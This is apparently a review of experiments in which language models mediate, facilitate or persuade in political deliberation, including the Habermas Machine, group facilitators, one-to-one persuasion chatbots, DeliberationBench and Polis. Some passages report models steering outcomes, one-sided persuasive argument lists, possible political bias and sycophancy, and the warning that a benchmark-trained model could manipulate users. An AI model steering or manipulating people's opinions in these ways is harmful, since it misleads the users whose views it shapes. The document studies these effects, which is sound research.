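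The evidence for prisons and asylum is much stronger than for the other three. With nine independent questions and no real effects, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. The prison and asylum results meet this threshold, but the other three meet it only if their exact p-values are well below 0.05.

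Even the two strong results do not show that the mediator moved opinion. Every group in the assembly used the Habermas Machine, so there was no comparison group without it. People who spend five minutes writing down their reasons for a view on prisons may reconsider it on their own. The opinion-exposure control can't settle this, because its main result was that groups did not become less divided, and participants could all have shifted in the same direction without becoming less divided.

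The assembly heard no expert testimony, so its results are evidence about a representative sample using the software rather than about a full citizens' assembly.

### Testing for bias in the model

Groups that never met might move in the same direction because people who reason together tend to reach similar conclusions, as Habermas thought, or because the same language model wrote all their statements. The second explanation deserves attention because language models can acquire a political slant in training, and four of the five shifts, all except national pride, were towards positions usually associated with the British left.

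To test this, the team calculated how often the statements for each group leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups with more of these statements also had more members who moved towards agreement. They found no significant relationship (estimated effect 0.11, p = 0.152). The article's opening summary goes further, stating that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

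The non-significant result does not rule out bias, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. Because both quantities are proportions, the possible effect can be roughly calculated. If 75% of the statements leaned towards "agree", instead of the 50% expected without bias, the central estimate implies that about 3% more of the participants would move towards agreement. At the top of the interval, the figure would be 6.5%, about half the shift on asylum. Bias of this size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but it could explain part of it.

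The test could also miss some kinds of bias. It relies on differences between groups, so it would detect little if the model slanted every group's statements by a similar amount. It also measures only how far a statement leaned for or against the proposition, so it would not register bias if the model wrote balanced statements that gave one side the better arguments.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used a similar test for the drift towards majorities. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were not significantly more likely to move towards the majority (p = 0.37). The researchers infer that the content of the statements, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view, caused any such movement. The result is compatible with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the estimate is again too uncertain to rule out an effect in either direction.

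Researchers could test this more directly by giving groups with similar opinions statements deliberately tilted toward one side or the other, then measuring how far people's opinions shifted in that direction. This would be more informative because it would show how much influence a biased mediator could have, which matters even if the Habermas Machine was fair.

### Replications and later use of the data

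As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication with new participants. The virtual citizens' assembly is a replication in a different sample, but the same researchers ran it with the same system. The 2026 paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues discusses the findings but reports no new experiment.

Other studies have rebuilt the system or reused data of this kind. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* compared a rebuilt version with a simpler method that generates several drafts and keeps the one with the best score. The simpler method did better on the automated measure for every number of drafts, but no groups deliberated, so the comparison could not test whether opinions changed. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses data from the virtual citizens' assembly to study ways of measuring ambiguity.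 *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses opinions from a 2023 UK experiment with a very similar procedure to study how vulnerable language models are when they write collective statements.

Critics have mostly questioned what the results mean instead of collecting new data. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), for example, calls the finding "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because participants may have accepted an agreeable framing without reasoning their way to it.

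Researchers could answer some of the open questions without new participants, because the team has published the questions it used and the human data used to train and evaluate the system. With the position ratings for each group, they could count how many of the newly unanimous groups began with a single dissenter. They could also calculate the variance within each group to see whether people moved closer together or only crossed the middle of the scale.

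## Language models as facilitators of live group discussion

Unlike the Habermas Machine, a language model facilitator joins people while they talk to each other, usually as another participant in a text chat. It can summarize what people have said, ask a quiet member to contribute, draw out information that nobody has shared, propose a compromise, add an argument the group has missed, or suggest gentler wording before someone sends a message. Some systems post at fixed times, while others use a model to assess after each new message whether stepping in would help.

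Experiments since 2023 show that language models facilitating live group discussion can change how people talk and, on some tasks, what they decide. There is much less evidence that they bring political opinions closer together, partly because few of the experiments measured that.

### Suggesting gentler wording

In an early experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people discuss US gun regulation online. In one condition, the pairs talked unaided. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-3 model occasionally offered one of the two people ways to rephrase a message before sending it, which that person could accept, edit or ignore. The two main outcomes were whether participants felt understood and respected in the conversation and how willing they were to respect opponents' views in politics generally (*AI Chat Assistants can Improve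 Conversations about Divisive Topics*, a 2023 preprint of the study).

The assistant improved the partner's rating of the conversation and made both people more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, but neither person's position on policy changed. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) found a similar pattern in a later experiment, reported in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. They used a language model to vary the justification, tone, partisanship and willingness to compromise of political messages, then studied people's replies. Messages that combined better justification, a better tone and more willingness to compromise were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to get a high-quality reply, and they made people more open to other viewpoints. The researchers found no evidence that political attitudes changed.

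### Dividing a charity budget

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM facilitator could help groups agree on how to donate real money. The 879 participants worked in groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the division for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. Their final choices determined how the researchers donated $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on how it was split.

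The first of the two studies, with 204 people, compared three models but had no rounds without a facilitator. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, gave every group one such round and two facilitated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model mainly summarized in one facilitated round, and in the other it looked for six common problems, such as uneven participation or hasty agreement, and spoke when it detected one.

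The team measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two figures in the group's allocations. Identical allocations give an α of 1, and figures shuffled at random give about 0. The team converted α to a scale from 0 to 100, where shuffled figures score about 25.

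Discussion alone raised the average score by 28.9 points. The rise was 31.8 points with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one, and neither differed significantly from the rise without a facilitator. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the summarizer's extra effect between −3 and +9 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The median score after an unfacilitated discussion was also 100, the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

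The score can be misleading for individual groups because it depends on how unequally members divide the money. For example, three people who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0, even though their allocations differ by only one percentage point. Three others who choose 70/20/10, 60/30/10 and 60/20/20 score about 95, even though they differ by only ten points. This doesn't seem to explain the lack of an effect, however, because simpler measures of the distance between allocations also showed little difference between facilitated and unfacilitated rounds.

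### Pooling information

Two other teams used a hidden-profile task, which, unlike dividing a charity budget, has a correct answer. The researchers distribute facts among the members so that the group can reliably identify the best option only by combining what they know. Groups often fail because they spend too much of the discussion on facts that everyone already knows.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, recruited 1,475 people and asked 281 groups to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting each advantage as +1 and each drawback as −1, but each of a group's five members saw a selection of facts that made the runner-up look best. The researchers randomly assigned groups to have no facilitator, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o,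 which posted every 90 seconds. The human facilitators were ordinary participants and received the same core instructions as the model, which were to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons.

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unfacilitated groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The gain seems to have come from the least active members. Everyone contributed at least one fact in 61% of groups with the model, compared with 39% of unfacilitated groups. The model may have achieved this by addressing particular people, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

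The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. A majority chose the best city in 23% of groups with the model, 30% with a human facilitator, 21% with the reminder and 31% with no help. These differences were not significant. If the groups with the model had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Instead, groups gave too much weight to facts about the city that all their members had favoured at the start.

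Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Members knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each had seen only some of the ratings. One version of the facilitator posted to the whole group, and another sent each member private messages during the discussion. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not given the right answer, to score from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarize, encourage a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. If the highest score exceeded 70, a second prompt had the model write the message.

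All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of unfacilitated groups and 56.5% of groups with either version of the facilitator. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were 4.11 times as high with the private facilitator as with none, and 4.75 times as high with the shared one. These odds ratios, combined with the number of correct groups, imply the following counts:

| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
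|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without a facilitator, 70% with the private one and 68% with the shared one. The facilitators made unanimity much more common but made unanimous groups only slightly more likely to be right. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, some of the gain may have come from groups where two members would have found the answer anyway and the facilitator helped persuade the third.

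The information that groups shared supports the same conclusion. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unfacilitated groups. Groups with the private facilitator averaged 1.9, not significantly more than unfacilitated groups. Yet their accuracy rose as much as with the shared facilitator, so the private version must have helped in some other way. Córdova and colleagues suggest that it may have made members more willing to accept information that contradicted their first choice.

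### Adding missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built ArgumentBot to raise important arguments that a group can miss even when its members share everything they know. They surveyed 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from the answers. Two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute chat, a language model compared the discussion with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted a message asking whether the group had considered it.

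The team ran two randomized experiments in the United Kingdom, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in groups of four or five. In the first, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments, and groups with it mentioned 16.2. In the second, the averages were 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the team labelled it. Calling it a moderator worked best. Calling it an ordinary participant had a significant effect in the first experiment but not in the second. Disclosing that it was an AI made no significant difference.

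The count excludes the bot's own messages but includes arguments that people repeated from it. The bot introduced three arguments in each discussion, so if group members repeated half of them, that alone would account for a rise of 1.5. The experiments therefore show that people engaged with more arguments, but not that the bot prompted them to think of new ones. The experiments did not test whether group members came to agree.

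Outside arguments may matter most in groups whose members already lean the same way, because such groups often become more extreme as they talk, an effect called group polarization. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, compared a facilitator that summarized common ground with one that added missing viewpoints drawn from a large Dutch survey. With the common-ground facilitator, more people moved further in the direction their group already favoured. The study had only 16 students and no unfacilitated discussions, so this result is a reason for a larger trial rather than evidence of harm. It does show why finding common ground might be undesirable, because a group could agree more closely on a position further from the views of people outside it.

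### Why the results differ

The experiments rewarded and measured different things.

| Study | Right answer? | Incentive | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | No | More influence over donations for groups that agreed | Change in consensus score |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Yes | Flat payment | Number of facts mentioned |
| Córdova and colleagues | Yes | Bonus if all three chose correctly | Unanimous correct vote |
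| Vuk and colleagues | No | Payment for contributing | Number of different arguments |

In a task with a right answer, members lack facts that others in the group have, and a facilitator can help by drawing those facts out. In the charity task, everyone had the same descriptions, so a facilitator had little to draw out. Disputes over values are closer to the charity task in this respect, although people who disagree about values may also lack relevant facts.

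The two hidden-profile experiments reached different results. With a model, the rate of correct decisions fell by about 8 percentage points in Alsobay and colleagues' study (rough 95% interval −23 to +6) and rose by about 24 in Córdova and colleagues' study (+7 to +41). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The most obvious explanation is that Alsobay and colleagues' task was harder. Their groups began with five people who had reason to favour the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one of the three already had reason to support the right one. Participants also knew the exact rule for identifying the best candidate, and the model's summaries counted each candidate's exceptional ratings for them.

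The facilitators also differed. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that chose when to speak and could challenge an early consensus, whereas GPT-4o posted on a timer and mainly collected and summarized information. One team counted majority decisions as successes and the other counted unanimous ones, so a facilitator that persuades a lone dissenter improves only the unanimous count. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is too early to credit the newer model or its better timing.

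The charity task had real stakes but was not adversarial. No participant lost money by giving way, and the rules rewarded agreement with or without a facilitator. People negotiating over their own taxes or jobs would have more reason to hold out, so a task that required participants to give up something of their own would test agreement better.

None of the four studies in the table measured whether people on opposite sides of a political issue moved closer together. Argyle and colleagues did measure positions on such an issue, with an unassisted control group, and found no change. Their assistant was not designed to produce agreement, so the result doesn't show that a facilitator built for that purpose would fail.

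### What participants felt and what changed

In the charity study, participants often said they liked the facilitators for making the discussion more inclusive, but the chat logs don't support this. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizer and 2.14 with the problem-spotting version. People also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present (14 per discussion instead of 15), and the summarizer wrote more words than all three members combined.

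Participants described feeling included when they explained which round they preferred, but their ratings after each round did not show a benefit from facilitation. On average, they rated how far they felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. Parisi and colleagues report a significant preference for facilitated discussion, but two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so someone choosing at random would pick a facilitated round two thirds of the time. Many people preferred the round without a facilitator, usually because their group had agreed easily.

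Participants' ratings can differ from a facilitator's measured effects. Alsobay and colleagues' model got more people to contribute, yet participants rated their groups no differently from those in other conditions. They rated the model better than human facilitators at drawing out and combining information, but also more distracting. In Córdova and colleagues' study, people preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight questions, although both produced the same number of correct decisions. Some disliked the idea that the private facilitator was telling each member something different.

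ArgumentBot made discussions broader, but participants in the second experiment felt they had less opportunity to take part, even though their shares of the conversation had not changed. They also rated the discussion as less representative under three of the four labels. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments may have seemed like interruptions, especially in a ten-minute chat.

These mismatches matter because developers often train and select models using people's preferences. A facilitator tuned for satisfaction could become better at acknowledging people without giving them more influence. Equal message counts don't guarantee influence either, since a group can ignore what one member says. A fuller test would record whose proposals the group adopted.

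### When the facilitator moves the outcome

A facilitator can change what a group decides without changing how closely its members agree. In the charity study, the average share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizer. Each round involved three charities, so an equal share would be about 33 percent, and the larger difference is about a sixth of that.

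Both differences had p-values below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for comparisons of nine charities under two facilitators. But the analysis was exploratory, and it compared final allocations rather than changes from members' initial ones. The charities were shuffled randomly between rounds, so groups that discussed this charity with a facilitator may by chance have liked it less to begin with. The p-values would also be too low if the team treated three people from the same discussion as independent.

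Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators influenced groups by repeating some members' proposals. Both versions had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, but restating a proposal can make it the starting point for everyone else. A discussion from the first study shows how this might work. One member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to an orphans' charity, while another split everything between the animal charities. The facilitator restated both proposals, then asked whether the group would accept 50/50/0. It also invited someone to argue for a small share for the orphans, but nobody did, and all three members accepted within about three minutes of the start. They might have reached the same decision without the facilitator, since all of them preferred the animal charities.

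Some facilitators influenced the choice more openly. In another discussion, GPT-5 mini began by offering three possible splits, and one participant replied with only the letter of an option. The model then repeatedly averaged the members' figures and asked them to accept the result. Averaging is an efficient way to reach a number, but it is also a decision rule that the group had not chosen, and it favors anyone who starts with an extreme demand.

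ArgumentBot influenced discussions through its list of arguments. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that the list contained expert and mainstream arguments but no fringe ones, which may have left some participants feeling less represented. Whoever compiles such a list affects what the group considers, even if the software selects from it at random.

Córdova and colleagues withheld the candidates' ratings from the model so that it could not deliberately steer the group to the right answer. That safeguard is hard to reproduce in a political discussion because a language model has already learned about the issue and the arguments on each side from its training data.

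## One-to-one conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot that talks with one person at a time can narrow disagreement without bringing opponents together. It can argue people on both sides towards a middle position, question them about their reasons until they soften an extreme view, or prepare them for a later discussion with other people. Experiments since late 2024 have tried all three approaches, and in most of the experiments some participants changed their positions. But someone who changes position after a private chat has heard only from the model, so closer ratings afterwards don't show that opponents have listened to each other.

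### Arguing both sides towards the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested the most direct method, persuading people toward the middle, on 811 US adults in December 2024. Participants rated what the next administration should do about Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 for keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose 4. The others could talk for six minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Walter instructed one version to persuade them that 4 was the best answer and used the other as a control.

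The persuasive chatbot had a separate list of fact-checked arguments against each side's view. The list for people who wanted less support included the point that the US did not pay very much, about 0.35% of its GDP. The list for people who wanted more support included the point that the US paid a lot, about $175 billion. Both figures can be true, but each list contained only one of them.

| Change in distance from the centre | Persuasive chatbot | Control chatbot |
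|---|---|---|
| Moved closer | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Moved further away | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Stayed at the same distance | 62.6% | 84.2% |

On average, the persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 steps closer to the centre than the control did. Walter's abstract describes this as a 20-percentage-point fall in polarization. It would be a 20% reduction if people had started about two steps from the centre. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 steps to 1.58.

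About a month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in a survey that Walter had disguised as another researcher's. The effect was still significant, which makes it less likely that people had only given the answer they thought was expected. Participants did not feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them. They reported understanding those people better than the control group did, but their scores had already been about 2.5 points higher out of 100 before the chat.

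The control chatbot was instructed to confirm people in their views and keep them from changing their minds. The control group's views barely moved overall, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have made people more extreme, but it may have prevented some softening that an impartial conversation would have allowed. The 0.39 may therefore overstate the persuasive chatbot's effect compared with an ordinary conversation.

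In August 2025 Walter ran a second experiment, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. Participants talked to a persuasive chatbot, talked to a person from the other side who could earn $1 for changing their opinion, or read a list of arguments. All three methods used the same arguments. Walter reports that each reduced polarization by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them. However, the reduction after human conversations was not significant on its own (p = 0.143).

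This experiment had no control group without persuasion, so it can't show that any of the methods worked. Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint of the scale, so regression to the mean alone would tend to reduce the average distance from the centre. The human persuaders also moved 0.12 of a step towards the centre, not significantly less than the people they were trying to persuade.

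Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the text and felt it addressed their concerns better, but the text changed their views at least as much. When they could share a $1 bonus with someone who held the opposite opinion, they gave an average of 20 to 25 cents in every condition. Personal attention from a chatbot seems to have added little to the effect of the arguments.

Which side a person argues may affect how much the conversation reduces polarization. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who defended their own view against an AI opponent with people who had to argue against their own view. Defending their own view reduced polarization more in the short term, both in opinions (d = 0.20) and in feelings about the other side (d = 0.21). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call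 0.2 small. The result suggests that hearing the opposing case from someone else reduces polarization more than having to construct it, at least at first.

### Asking people for their reasons

A chatbot can also ask questions without arguing for anything. One reason to expect this to moderate people's views is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something. As Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues found that people became less extreme about a policy when they had to explain, step by step, how it would work. Listing reasons for one's position can instead entrench it, because people who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already believe.

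*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments on Socratic dialogue with 5,000 participants. In *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, Braley and colleagues (2025) registered a design that matches these experiments, in which the chatbot asks open questions about a participant's argument but offers no answers or opinions. Their plan for the experiment on whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy firearms included comparison groups that would write a paragraph of reasons on their own, talk to a chatbot about their emotions, get help with grammar, or wait for two minutes.

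Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions on guns more than solitary writing or either of the other chatbots, so the effect is unlikely to have come merely from writing down reasons or using an AI. The other experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

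Of the three issues, the effect was largest for abortion, on which Democrats and Republicans in the sample had initially agreed most. The people who moved most had little confidence in their initial view, were easily swayed by cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. A strongly committed partisan would probably move less. After a month, some effects had lasted and others had not, and there was little sign that people had become more moderate on issues they had not discussed.

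According to the paper's analysis of the conversations, participants' positions softened because they considered other perspectives more, even without improvement in their arguments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better arguments are what change minds in deliberation. The chatbot could also have influenced participants through its questions, because a question can introduce a consideration as effectively as a statement can. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, but people can't easily notice which questions a chatbot never asked.

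### Preparing people for a discussion

Li and colleagues tested whether a private conversation with a chatbot improves the group discussion that follows. Their final sample was 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, their knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then talked by text for ten minutes with no AI present.

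The team scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on qualities such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments and try to build consensus. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than those that watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that reflected alone (d = 0.27). A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38 against the video), while groups with no opposing views showed no clear difference.

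Gemma 4, the language model behind the chatbot, also scored the discussions, so the scores could favour a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. However, Li and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with those from a Gemini model and with human checks of 108 messages. A higher score doesn't mean that a group agreed more.

Right after the activity, people who had talked to the chatbot reported a better understanding of opponents' reasons than those who had reflected alone or watched the video. Those who had reflected alone held slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video (d = 0.14), as the research on solitary reasoning would predict. Most of these differences disappeared after the group discussion.

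Over the whole experiment, individual positions shifted by almost the same amount whether participants used the chatbot (0.73 points on a seven-point scale), reflected alone (0.76) or watched the video (0.79). The chatbot mainly affected when positions shifted. About 30% of chatbot users changed their rating before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, and the chatbot users then moved less during the discussion.

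During the discussion, the distance between a group's two most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points in groups that had first used the chatbot, 0.45 in those that had reflected alone and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to build deeper consensus, but these figures support that only weakly. If the estimates for all three conditions are about as uncertain as the published p-value for the video groups implies, the 0.19-point gap between the chatbot and video groups is about the size of its standard error. The evidence is clearer that people who had never spoken to the chatbot also converged once they talked to each other.

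### Comparison with deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx created *DeliberationBench* to test whether ordinary conversations with a chatbot influence people in a democratically legitimate way. The researchers did not instruct the chatbots to moderate or to ask Socratic questions. They used deliberative polls as the standard because people can accept a fair process without first agreeing on which opinions it should produce.

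The researchers gathered 65 policy proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 people to a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

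For each proposal, the team compared the average change after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. This held for questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

The correlation is evidence against the worry that chatbots push the public in directions that informed citizens would reject. It remained significant within political parties and among people with similar initial views. But a correlation across proposals doesn't measure the size of the changes. If every shift after a chatbot conversation were a tenth of the shift in the poll, the correlation would still be perfect.

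It also compares averages, which can hide opposite changes among individuals. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 2, 8 and 8. After a deliberative poll they rate it 4, 5, 7 and 8, and after chatbot conversations 2, 2, 10 and 10. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, even though the poll brought the four people closer together and the chatbot conversations drove them further apart.

Something similar happened in the experiment, on a much smaller scale. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after chatbot conversations about US politics and by 0.10 after those about AI. The rise was significant compared with people's earlier ratings, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues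 suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the contrast, but they did not test this.

Shifts in the same direction also don't show that chatbot users and poll participants changed their views for the same reasons. Poll participants heard from experts and from people who disagreed with them, and had to respond in front of others. A chatbot user could move the same way after learning one relevant fact, trusting a confident answer or following a hint about which view is respectable. A leaflet with the same facts might produce the same correlation. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and advise developers against training models to do well on the benchmark. A model could score highly by using any means that worked, including manipulation, to push users towards the polls' results.

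### Common persuasion and mutual exchange

People's views can converge because one source influences everybody (common persuasion) or because people influence each other (mutual exchange). Both can narrow a group's disagreement by the same amount. In the invented example below, two groups rate a proposal from 1 to 7. Under common persuasion, a chatbot moves each person's rating halfway towards 4. Under mutual exchange, each person's rating moves halfway towards their own group's average.

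| | Before | After common persuasion | After mutual exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, 5, 7 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Group B | 1, 3, 5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Gap between group averages | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Common persuasion and mutual exchange both halve the distance between the extremes within each group. Under common persuasion, the chatbot's instructions determine where people end up, and an operator who preferred 6 could change one line of the prompt. Where they end up under mutual exchange depends on who is in the group.

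Walter's chatbot experiments are clear cases of common persuasion. Supporters and opponents of aid to Ukraine moved towards each other without learning anything about each other, and neither side knew the other had moved. This limits the result's political use, because people seeking a compromise need to know what their opponents would accept. The groups that watched a video in Li and colleagues' experiment are a clear case of exchange, at least in the discussion stage. The Habermas Machine falls in between, since participants learn about each other's views through a text that one model writes for all of them.

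Real data will rarely be as tidy as the table. Good arguments can move separate groups in the same direction without a common persuader. In Li and colleagues' experiment, average opinion turned against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements whether or not people had used the chatbot. A more reliable test would randomly vary the source of influence. Final positions that changed with the chatbot's target would suggest common persuasion, while positions that changed with other group members' views would suggest exchange.

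Common persuasion is not always worse, since an accurate briefing can correct the same mistake in thousands of people. Human deliberation also relies on it: everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same material and hears the same experts, so some of the change in their views may come from those sources rather than the discussion. Li and colleagues cite research by Goodin and Niemeyer on citizens' juries, small panels that study an issue together. In that research, members' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

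## Polis and the mapping of opinion groups

Polis is an online consultation platform used to find statements that opposing groups both support. It doesn't argue for a position as Walter's chatbot does, and participants can't reply to each other as they could in a group discussion.

### From votes to a map

An organiser starts a conversation with an open question, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on.

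*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software records votes in a table called a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as 1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so in a large conversation most of the table is empty. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

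Next, the software reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. If those who want more buses also tend to want bike lanes and higher taxes, a single direction can capture much of the difference between them and their opponents. Each participant becomes a point on a map, near others who vote similarly. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that the axes don't stand for any particular statement or variable. To learn what divides the two sides of the map, a reader has to check which statements they voted on differently.

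Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre, as if they were moderates. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. The distance doubles for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

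Finally, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the points into opinion groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best separates them. It never tries a single group, so every Polis map shows at least two, even if the participants mostly agree. The presence of groups is therefore not evidence of polarization by itself.

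The software shows people statements in an order that is only partly random. It is more likely to show statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that many participants have agreed with. A statement with 90% agreement gets nine times the weight of an otherwise similar one with 30%. This makes good use of people's time, but unpopular statements reach fewer voters as a result.

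### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-informed consensus, or group-aware consensus in the 2021 paper:

C(s) = Π (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

Here A_g is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement s, V_g is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed, and Π means the software multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme score. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the group's figure is 2/3 instead of 1.

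In the invented example below, group A has 100 voters and group B has 20.

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 | 15 | 95 | 0.58 |
| Statement 2 | 99 | 4 | 103 | 0.22 |

The score for statement 1 is 81/102 × 16/22, or about 0.79 × 0.73. For statement 2 it is 100/102 × 5/22, or about 0.98 × 0.23. Statement 2 has more supporters and would win an ordinary vote, but most of group B rejects it. Because no factor can exceed 1, a low factor for any group keeps the score low.

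The score gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. This protects minorities, as intended, but it also gives each member of a small group far more influence over the score than a member of a much larger one. People who wanted to block a statement could try to vote as a bloc until the software recognised them as a group.

A high score doesn't always mean every group is in favour. A statement with 99% support in one group and 50% in the other scores about the same as one with 70% in both. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. With 80% support in every group, a statement scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so it makes little sense to compare scores from different conversations.

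### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. It was part of vTaiwan, a process in which online consultation led to face-to-face talks and then to legislation. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

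The software found two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The main axis of the map accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6%, so the map left out more than 70%. Some of that will have been noise, but some may have been real disagreement within the groups.

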